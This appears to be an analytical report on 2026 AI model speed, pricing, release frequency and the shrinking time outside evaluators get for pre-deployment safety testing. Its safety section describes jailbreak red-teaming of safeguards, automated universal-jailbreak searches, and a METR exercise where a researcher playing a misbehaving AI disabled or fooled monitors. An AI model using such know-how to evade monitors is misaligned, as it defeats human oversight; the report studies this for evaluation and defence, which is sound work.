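Five days after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI released Codex-Spark, which writes more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. It is fast partly because it is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. At launch, it took only text and could handle 128,000 tokens at a time. By default, it makes small edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks.

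Willison asked both models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, a favorite informal test of his, and found the slower model's pelican "a lot better". But the faster model let a programmer stay absorbed in the work and try one change after another. OpenAI released it first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers as a research preview, and within ten days had raised its speed to over 1,200 tokens per second.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, is a mixture-of-experts model that takes text, images, audio and video. Google's *Gemini 3.5* puts its output speed at four times that of other frontier models, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article in The Batch, gives 204 tokens per second. The model outscored the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on several tests of coding and multi-step tasks. A new, fast model can therefore beat an older, bigger one, although faster models are usually less capable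 than slower ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.5 Flash was expensive for its class, at three times the price of Gemini 3 Flash, but Google made it the default in the Gemini app and in the AI mode of Google Search worldwide on the day of release.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast

OpenAI's most ambitious fast service, Ultrafast, runs the full-size flagship GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware. It follows a deal for 750 megawatts of low-latency computing that OpenAI (2026) announced on 14 January. When OpenAI first showed Sol on 26 June, it promised a version running at up to 750 tokens per second in July, initially for selected customers. The limited preview began on 13 August, five weeks after Sol became available to the public at ordinary speed.

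OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 14 times the standard, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. At the maximum speed, a 2,000-token answer would take under 3 seconds to generate instead of 37. Cerebras says that Ultrafast uses the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard service, so customers paid only for speed.

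Whole tasks speed up less than writing does, because they also include steps such as running tools and reading files. On a sample of professional work such as legal and financial documents, Cerebras found that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. If writing sped up by the full factor of 14, it must have taken about 88% of the original time. For an hour-long job, that would mean 53 minutes of writing and 7 minutes of everything else. Ultrafast would cut the writing to just under 4 minutes and leave the other 7 minutes unchanged, for a total of about 11.

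Any further increase in output speed could save at most those 4 minutes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions where the model spends more of its time writing, the speedup was 6.9 times. These are a vendor's own comparisons, but they are more useful to a buyer than the figure of 14. They also matter for safety evaluations that give a model a time limit.

The desire for speed may also have influenced the model's design. In *The Sol Also Rises*, the newsletter writer mtslive suggests that OpenAI built Sol to fit within Cerebras's limited memory and gave up some raw intelligence to do so. The evidence is thin and consists mainly of two points: Sol's pre-training reportedly ended two months after the Cerebras deal, and GPT-5.5 never ran on the same hardware. A shortage of Cerebras systems could explain the second point just as well.

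Within two months, OpenAI had also brought Ultrafast to GPUs. Harris (2026) reported in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that on 1 October OpenAI offered the model in the API and to some ChatGPT and Codex users, at up to eight times standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. OpenAI had used internal models to improve the software that runs on those chips. Developers can evidently make a frontier model several times faster without specialized hardware.

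### How fast prices have fallen

Faster responses cost extra at any given moment, but a fixed level of ability has become much cheaper over time. Epoch AI tracked the price per million tokens of matching well-known models' scores on six benchmarks. It fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 answered 33% of them correctly in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 answered 53% correctly at 12 cents per million tokens.

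Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a much lower rate, 5 to 10 times a year. They give three reasons for the gap:

- They counted the cost of completing a whole benchmark, where Epoch AI had counted the price per token. Suppose tokens become ten times cheaper but a new reasoning model writes five times as many of them to solve the same problem. Epoch AI's method records a tenfold fall, theirs a twofold one.
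- Their data start in April 2024, a year later than Epoch AI's, and so miss any steep early drops.
- They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The first reason matters most to someone with a task to finish, because they pay for every token the model needs. The rate of price decline also depends on the performance level chosen. In the new data, prices on the science questions fell by a factor of about 31 a year for models in the top range, but only 1.7 a year in the bottom range. The data on software engineering were so sparse that they are consistent with no fall in price.

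In the same study, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms lower the price of a given level of ability by a factor of roughly three a year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked at models with downloadable weights, which any company can serve, so competition should keep prices near cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. Because fast service costs more, they used the cheapest provider of each model wherever possible. Their trend therefore describes the price of ability at whatever speed that provider offers, and the price of fast answers may have changed differently.

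Neither study covers 2026, when some list prices rose. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Gundlach and colleagues had already found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. The savings go mainly to people who are content with models as capable as last year's.

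## Do faster answers and multimodal input bring new capabilities to users sooner?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, only paying subscribers could use it in ChatGPT. Free users got a GPT-4-level model fourteen months later, on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Both dates appear in OpenAI's changelog, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026). GPT-4o is a good example of efficiency bringing a capability to more people, but its voice mode arrived months after its text.

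### Cheaper models for free users

OpenAI said that efficiency work "at every layer of the stack" had let it offer a GPT-4-level model much more broadly. Subscribers got message limits up to five times higher than free users, so the cost of running the model presumably still limited free use.

A model that needs less computation per token is usually both faster and cheaper to run, so the benefits of speed and low cost are hard to separate. Cost probably mattered more here. OpenAI could have given free users a slow model if it was cheap, but it could hardly have afforded to give millions of people an expensive one, however fast. Charging extra for speed can also restrict access. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan, the only one of its Pro plans that includes the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra. Advertising may also help pay for free use, as OpenAI began showing ads to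 free users in the UK in June 2026.

Free users now wait much less for a new generation of models. GPT-5.6 Luna became their default about four weeks after its general release in July 2026. GPT-6 Luna appeared in OpenAI's work and coding products on 22 September and began reaching free users' chats on 8 October, one day after paying users' chats began switching to GPT-6 Sol.

These waits are not quite comparable with the fourteen months for GPT-4, however, because free users got the flagship model in 2024 but got Luna, the fast, cheap member of its family, in 2026. Subscribers got the stronger Sol. A small, efficient model lets a developer bring its latest generation to everyone within weeks and still charge for its strongest model.

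### Do people use a faster product more?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) recount in *Worth the Wait?* that, long before chatbots, researchers had linked slow websites to lower satisfaction and less use. The same effect is harder to measure in chatbots because hard questions tend to get long, slow answers, and the strongest models are often the slowest. Someone who leaves after a long wait may have left because of the wait, the question or the answer.

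Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using delays caused by congestion. On busy days, answers of the same length from the same model took longer to arrive, for reasons unrelated to the user or the question. The researchers studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each time the wait in the first exchange doubled, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by 1.3 percentage points.

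The reported effect sizes imply that about 22% of visitors normally asked a second question. If 1,000 visitors waited 20 seconds instead of 10, about 13 fewer would ask one, out of roughly 220. Most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of waits, so cutting a wait from two seconds to one would probably prevent very little of it. The researchers found an effect in the same direction in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies.

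They also found that an answer can appear too quickly. When a visitor typed a question that a model had already answered, compar:IA randomly chose whether to generate a new answer bit by bit or show a stored one all at once. The researchers compared votes on 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the text superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared at once.

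*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a laboratory experiment, gives a similar hint. It varied the time to first token and then showed every answer at 25 tokens per second. In one task, participants improved a draft email to a friend. Chen and colleagues report that participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds, and that the delay did not change how they used the model. But participants had to finish their task, so their behavior may differ from that of website visitors, who can leave.

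Delay seems to do more harm in spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) had people talk to virtual characters that replied after different delays. After longer delays, people felt less engaged, judged the character less competent and were less willing to talk to it again. Their willingness to talk again is a stated intention, which is weaker evidence than the behavior of real users.

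OpenAI's usage figures are large but difficult to interpret. The 150 million people a week that it reported in July 2026 include people who only dictate messages, for whom the speed of a spoken reply makes no difference. In November OpenAI said voice usage had nearly doubled since the launch of GPT-Live, but it did not say whether it was counting people, conversations or minutes. During those four months it also connected voice to newer models, changed the daily limits and let voice users work with their connected apps. Any of these changes could have raised usage.

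Willison (2026) had mostly stopped using the earlier voice mode because its model was too old and weak for good brainstorming. For such users, a better model would have mattered more than a quicker reply.

Even if speed raises demand, that demand may not be for stronger models. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) looked at OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. About 84% of the tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best available. In one week of August, six models carried about 80% of the traffic. They offered roughly 77% of the best model's performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. The data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they may understate the use of top models.

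This fits with Cawley's report that developers move to new models within weeks, because a new model doesn't have to be stronger. This demand rewards a company for releasing another fast, cheap variant. Customers pay less for existing abilities, but the next advance does not necessarily arrive sooner.

### Why GPT-4o's voice mode came late

OpenAI showed GPT-4o holding a spoken conversation on 13 May 2024 and started rolling out its text and image capabilities that day. It planned to give the new voice mode to a small group of subscribers in late June, but on 25 June it announced a delay of at least a month (9to5Google, 2024). Digital Trends reported that the small group got access in July and all paying subscribers in September, about four months after the announcement. VentureBeat reported that live video and screen sharing, which OpenAI had also previewed in May, arrived in December, about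 seven months after the announcement.

The South China Morning Post quoted OpenAI's three reasons for the June delay. OpenAI wanted the model to get better at detecting and refusing certain content, was still improving the user experience, and had to prepare its infrastructure to serve millions of people "while maintaining real-time responses". The need for fast responses therefore helped delay the release. Few people notice when a written answer arrives half a second late, but losing half a second of sound in the middle of a word makes a call unpleasant.

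Similar problems appeared two years later with GPT-Live. Before its launch, OpenAI ran the new system silently alongside the old one on a growing share of real voice conversations. Uberti and Malkani (2026) report in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a supporting component became overloaded earlier than load tests had predicted, long calls put pressure on memory, and some users' calls went to distant data centers, which added delay. Faults that depended on long calls and reconnections rarely appeared in short tests. Text products need testing too, but they don't have to deliver audio on schedule many times a second for an hour.

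Once GPT-4o was ready, the extra work on audio did not delay its text abilities, because OpenAI released features in stages. If it had released everything together, all users would have waited until autumn or winter. Training one network on text, images and sound may have taken longer than training it on text alone, but outsiders cannot tell whether a text-only GPT-4o would have been ready before May.

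Fast text products have also launched in stages. Codex-Spark accepted only text when it came out, and Ultrafast reached a few selected customers five weeks after the public got the same model at ordinary speed.

### How delegation shortens the wait

GPT-4o's voice mode was quick because a single model did everything. That design also meant OpenAI could not make it smarter without training a new voice model, and users had to wait two years for a new generation.

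The slower chain of three models did not have this problem, because its middle stage was an ordinary text model that OpenAI could replace with a newer one. When OpenAI demonstrated its three generations of voice technology in July 2026, it ran the old chain with GPT-5.5 Instant. The faster design was limited to a model from 2024, so users had to choose between quick replies and recent capabilities.

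Delegation removes much of this conflict. The conversational model handles speech, and a separate text model handles the harder reasoning. Uberti and Malkani describe a clean boundary between the two parts, which lets developers change the tools and background behavior without touching the part that streams audio. At launch, OpenAI promised to update the background model as new models came out.

The dates below show how long several models took to reach OpenAI's voice products:

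| Voice product | Design | Source of its reasoning | First release of that model | Arrival in voice | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode | Single model | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | September 2024 | About 4 months |
| GPT-Realtime-2, for developers | Single model | "GPT-5-class" reasoning | August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | About 9 months |
| GPT-Live | Delegation | GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 (general release) | 9 September 2026 | 62 days |
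| GPT-Live | Delegation | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 (limited release) | 9 September 2026 | 6 days |

The second row combines two reports. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2 to Power Smarter Voice Apps* (2026) describes the product as OpenAI's first voice model with GPT-5-class reasoning, and The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2 for Live Voice AI and New Voice API Models* (2026) gives the date.

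The last wait looks very short partly because most text users did not have Astra yet either. On 3 September only a limited set of organizations had access, and OpenAI planned to expand it over the following days. Voice users may therefore have got Astra at about the same time as everyone else, which would still be much better than a two-year wait.

The release of GPT-5.6 shows that delegating to a background model makes a quick upgrade possible but doesn't guarantee one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release* (2026) noted that OpenAI launched GPT-Live with GPT-5.5 in the background just before GPT-5.6's broad release. By the next day, GPT-Live was a version behind, and it stayed behind for two months.

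An upgrade may take time partly because a background model has to be fast enough for conversation. The voice model can fill a short pause, but according to Uberti and Malkani it "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". The engineers therefore load the conversation into the stronger model before the user has asked anything difficult, and they adjust how much it reasons and writes. If OpenAI could cut a strong model's response time from two minutes to five seconds, voice users could have abilities that would otherwise be of little use to them on the phone. This is the most direct link between faster responses and faster deployment, because faster inference makes a strong model usable in a product where people won't wait.

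Delegation gives users the background model's abilities, but it doesn't improve the voice model's own hearing or speech. OpenAI needed a new version, GPT-Live-1.1, to give its voices more natural accents in October. Delegation also didn't give GPT-Live the video and screen sharing that it lacked at launch. In November OpenAI announced that it would retire the older voice modes on 11 December, but keep Advanced Voice for video and screen sharing until GPT-Live supported them.

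### What counts of releases measure

The leading developers are releasing models more often, whatever effect speed has on any one product. The size of the increase depends greatly on what one counts.

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, collected the dates of 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Related models launched on the same day count as one release. 新智元 counted the flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which an AI search tool compiled automatically and which may contain errors, has a much broader list of 223 models from ten developers. The average number of days between releases was as follows:

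| Releases counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagships of seven developers (Segreto) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Flagships of OpenAI alone (Segreto) | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Flagships of Anthropic alone (Segreto) | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic together (新智元) | 73 | – | – | 18 |
| Public language models of ten developers (Keenable) | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

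The 2026 figures cover only part of the year, and the 3.9 comes from dividing the 212 days to the end of July by the 55 models listed.

The pooled figures are flawed because they can show a faster pace of releases when only the number of developers has grown. If N developers each release a model every d days, a new model appears every d/N days on average. Five developers that each release every 55 days produce one model every 11 days. If five more join at the same pace, a model appears every 5.5 days. The overall pace has doubled, but no company has become faster, and a customer who uses only one company's models would notice no difference.

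Segreto calls this a composition effect and corrects for it by looking at one company at a time. OpenAI still sped up about threefold and Anthropic about fourfold between 2024 and 2026. The evidence for other developers is less clear. Segreto found that Google's average gap between releases grew in 2026. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which leaves out minor versions, shows Google's release pace as nearly flat through 2025 and then fast in the spring of 2026. It found a sustained acceleration only at OpenAI and Anthropic.

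The same effect can occur within a single company. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. But its recent Opus models came out on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, at gaps of 57 and 60 days, so a customer who waits for each new Opus would have seen no acceleration. Anthropic also had other product lines, such as Fable and Mythos, with their own release dates.

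OpenAI's autumn releases followed the same pattern. It introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. These releases were 19 days apart on average, but the two Astra releases were 75 days apart.

Even careful counts for a single company can differ. For roughly the first half of 2026, Segreto puts Anthropic's average gap at 29 days, while 新智元 puts it at 46. The direction of these trends is more reliable than any particular number.

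### Do frequent releases mean faster progress?

Suppose a laboratory improves its best model by a steady 12 points a year on some test. Its users are on average six points behind the laboratory if it releases a model once a year, and half a point behind if it releases one every month. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore gives users models that score 5.5 points higher on average, even though the researchers work no faster.

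If improvements come at a steady rate and a company releases a model every d days, each improvement waits an average of d/2 days for the next release. By this rough measure, OpenAI's users waited about 52 days in 2024 and 18 in 2026. Getting an improvement 34 days sooner is a real benefit, but even daily releases would save only another 17 days. The calculation leaves out testing and other preparation, which could take longer than the wait for a release date.

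Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that "a higher cadence of releases mechanically looks like faster progress". To guard against this, one version of the analysis assumed that capabilities rose gradually between record-setting models instead of jumping on release days. Three of the four measures still showed an acceleration: a general index of capabilities, the length of tasks that models can complete, and performance in mathematics. The fourth, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed none.

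The acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models usually take longer to answer, so the largest recent change in the pace of progress came with slower responses. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that quick answers drive new capabilities. Most of the evidence is from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

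Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's general index has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year. If OpenAI's models kept up with that trend, the gain per release fell from about 2 points to about 1.3 as the gap between releases shrank from 52 days to 35.

Tunguz found something similar in a different index. Since November 2025, the major developers have together released about 20 models a month, with no upward trend. Large jumps in the best score have come about every three and a half months, or once every 70 models or so. Most of those models presumably offered a lower price, a quicker answer or a small improvement.

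### Other reasons for quicker releases

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the crowded first week of September 2026 by telling CNBC that everyone was iterating faster, partly because people had come back from their summer holidays, according to IT之家. Competition is probably a bigger reason. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, with private valuations close to $1 trillion each, and neither could risk looking slow. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI startup Runpod, said that companies now had to make noise constantly. That pressure gives them reason to announce three small updates separately instead of saving them for one large announcement.

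Post-training lets a developer improve an existing model without repeating the expensive first stage of training. In June and August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol without changing their names. Had it called them GPT-5.5.1 and GPT-5.6.1, some counts would have included two more releases. Segreto attributes part of the recent acceleration to a switch from occasional flagships to frequent smaller versions, and notes that a company can make that switch only once. Variants such as Sol, Terra and Luna also raise the count when they come out on different days.

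新智元 attributes the faster releases to AI now helping to build its successors. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. This might help explain Anthropic's many summer releases, but it cannot explain why the company's average gap between releases had already halved in 2025. Coding assistants working under close human direction may have contributed by then, so AI's total effect could be larger than these percentages suggest. But SwiftAlerts notes that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could explain the same release pattern.

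Faster answers and multimodal input are weaker candidates. Anthropic's gap had already halved before it launched its first fast mode in February 2026. Google has put a lot of work into fast multimodal models, but the counts do not show it speeding up steadily. Faster inference might still help inside the labs, since an engineer whose coding assistant finishes in ten minutes instead of an hour can try more ideas in a day. These counts cannot isolate that effect.

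The case that speed and multimodality bring capabilities to users sooner is stronger for particular products. Efficiency helped OpenAI offer GPT-4o to free users, and delegation shortened voice users' wait for a stronger model. Neither example shows that OpenAI finished its next model earlier.

### Models that stay inside the laboratories

Release dates also can't be used to track models that are never released. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

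One participant, a PhD student, described how a company could train a large model, keep it private, and use it to train cheaper models for the public. Customers might then see many fast new products and conclude that deployment was speeding up, while the gap between those products and the company's best model grew. The release interval would fall, but the release lag of the strongest model would keep growing because the company would never release it.

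A popular voice product could add to the pressure to keep models private. Another participant, formerly at a frontier company, estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would make a company reluctant to use its chips to serve customers. Uberti and Malkani explain that voice sessions stay open and send audio continuously, so the system needs capacity for them even while nobody is talking.

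Laboratories also have a financial reason to release new capabilities. A startup founder in the same study thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra fits that view better. The company promoted Astra for coding and research, the abilities that the researchers expected to stay private, and had it supporting ChatGPT's voice feature within a week. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had a stronger model at the time.

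## Can safety testing keep up with quicker releases and faster models?

In 2026 OpenAI has released a flagship model about every 35 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as a suitable time for outside experts to test a model. A company can release models this often and still allow four weeks for testing if it tests one model while it trains the next. But the testing would fill most of the gap between releases, and companies have usually given outside testers much less time.

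Faster answers create a different problem for safety tests, which usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task or how long it may work. A model that writes 14 times as fast can do much more within a time limit, and someone misusing it can also do much more in the same amount of time.

### From six months to three working days

OpenAI said it spent six months on GPT-4, a period that included its own safety research and improvements to the model. People who argue that testing has shrunk usually use this figure as their baseline, but it doesn't measure how long outsiders had to test a finished product. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but did not state how long each had access.

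Later system cards and evaluators' reports often state how long testing lasted. miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the results. The table shows some of them, with approximate working days. METR and SecureBio are nonprofit research organizations, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body.

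| Model | Outside tester | Reported time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | 5 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
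| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

All of these periods are far shorter than six months, but they did not shrink steadily. METR spent about three times as long on GPT-5 as on GPT-4.5. It received its first version of GPT-5 exactly four weeks before release and delivered preliminary results after three weeks. For o3, the 15 days in OpenAI's system card match the three weeks in METR's report if OpenAI counted working days.

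The list leaves out models whose developers did not disclose a length of time, so it may not represent the industry. An evaluator with a week's access may also have spent less than a week testing.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the shortest testing window. AISI got three working days, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a week. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in AI models, received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, before the model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card.

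OpenAI allowed more time for one part of its work on GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organizations began testing the model's safeguards for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse, on 3 June, 36 days before general release. They had been testing for 23 days when the first chosen partners received the model on 26 June. A limited preview can therefore allow more testing before the public gets a model, but the first customers receive it after less testing.

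### What OpenAI's staff and testers told reporters

In 2024, The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI safety staff had felt pressure to hurry their tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, according to three people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said in the Sun Journal's reprint of the article. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a recently adopted policy for checking whether a model could help cause severe harm such as a biological attack.

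A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took a single week and said this was enough time to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had held rehearsals beforehand and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that, if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Held also promised more time in future.

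The single week reported by the Post was for the Preparedness tests, which the team could start only when it had the model that OpenAI meant to launch. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o also describes outside testing from early March to late June 2024, including about two and a half months before the launch, but those testers used snapshots of the model from different stages of training.

The Financial Times published a similar account in April 2025, just before the release of o3. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers said they now had "just days" for evaluations that had once taken months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4's testers had found some concerning capabilities only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the new pace "reckless".

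The newspaper also found that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests only on older, weaker models. In these tests, specialists train a model further on custom data to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such training, that it follows best practices and documents them, and that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

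METR had three weeks to test o3, but this does not refute the eight people's accounts, because testers of the same model can get very different amounts of time. Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, but OpenAI confirmed the main claim about GPT-4o. In its reported replies to the 2025 story, OpenAI defended the quality of the tests more than their length.

### What a short window leaves out

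The EU code of July 2025, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a proposed standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure as the time often needed to assess "substantially novel systems". AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20 days. METR had access to GPT-5 for 20 weekdays, counted from the first version to the day before release.

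According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests, try known attacks and find obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design new tests, build the extra software that brings out a model's full abilities, or repeat runs that failed. This matters most when a model has a new ability, because nobody will have written a test for it yet.

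Rare behavior also takes many trials to find. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A computer can run 3,000 short questions in an afternoon, but three days is far too short if each task takes the model several hours and an expert has to review the results.

Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators and may have to delay the release. If the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the evaluators will have tested a different version from the one the public gets.

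Evaluators also have a workload problem. Seven leading developers together released a flagship about every eight days in 2026, so an organization that spent four weeks testing each one would have three or four under test at all times. Multiple variants add to the work. GPT-5.6 came as three models at once, and it was the first OpenAI family whose smaller, faster models reached "High", the lower of two risk levels in the Preparedness Framework. The outside capability evaluations in OpenAI's system card all concern Sol, the strongest of the three. OpenAI reasoned that if Sol fell short of "Critical", the upper level for cyberattacks, the weaker Terra and Luna did as well. This is a sensible way to save effort if the smaller models have no strengths that Sol lacks.

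#### Better access as well as more time

Evaluators could also get more from each day if they could see more of the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs, and the developer tells them a little about its training and safeguards. This might suit a minor update.
- The second adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, including the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. The developer shares its test methods and figures on how well its safeguards work. This might suit a large jump in ability.
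- The third opens the model's internal workings fully, along with complete reports of the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues would consider it for a step change in ability, or where the decision to release depends on the results.

The second level could shorten some of the work in the example above. If the dangerous behavior is a specific short answer, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate how often the model would give it instead of asking 3,000 times.

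The main objection is security. An evaluator who sees token probabilities can work out parts of the model's design, and one who learns how to bypass a filter could leak the method. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, so the model never leaves the developer's servers. They point to audits in other industries, where temporary accounts and access logs are routine.

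OpenAI gave the organizations that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards some information that ordinary attackers don't get. These testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt, so they could find weak points faster.

### Testing without a longer wait

The strongest reply to complaints about short testing windows is that computers can run many tests in parallel, so the number of days doesn't show how much testing was done. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without redesign. Ten thousand chips could do in about three days what would take one chip about 80 years.

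The best jailbreak OpenAI found in its first internal campaign let an attacker solve 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, but none after OpenAI strengthened its defenses. Still, the large automated search had evidently left gaps that skilled people with good access could find quickly. AISI found universal jailbreaks of its own in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further work to turn up similar ones. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks that AISI had reported.

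OpenAI also uses automation to forecast everyday problems. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. A program then checks the new replies for forbidden content. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gave an estimate of 8.6 harassment policy violations per 100,000 replies. To check the method, OpenAI simulated the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's actual behavior. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The method needs little time from experts, so it suits frequent releases. However, OpenAI left out conversations with images or sound, so the forecast doesn't cover multimodal use, which has grown quickly.

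Evaluators can also start testing while a model is still in training. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, for example. OpenAI told the Financial Times that such versions were nearly identical to the final models, while a former technical employee called the practice bad. Both could be right about different models, because a late version differs little from the finished one, but a final round of training can add abilities or change how readily a model refuses requests. Early tests are most informative if the developer repeats a few of them on the final version and explains any differences in the results.

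Reviews of a whole company need not fit between training and release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions reviews of companies' own risk assessments, including Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. In one exercise, a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models, whose notes companies can read, would find it very hard to do the same.

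Such a review also covers models that a company uses internally before release, or never releases. But it can go out of date, so a review from March may not hold for a model that finished training in June. METR dealt with this in its work on GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to update its answers to an earlier questionnaire, which takes far less time than starting again.

Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI runs automated attacks on GPT-5.6 continuously and has a team to respond to new jailbreaks. Public use is far more varied than anything a group of testers could produce. But after a jailbreak is discovered, anyone who knows of it can use it until it is fixed. Disputes about a model's risk can also continue after release. In late July, about two weeks after GPT-5.6 reached the public, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that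 some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly applied its safeguards against misbehaving models inside the company.

### How many tokens should a safety test allow?

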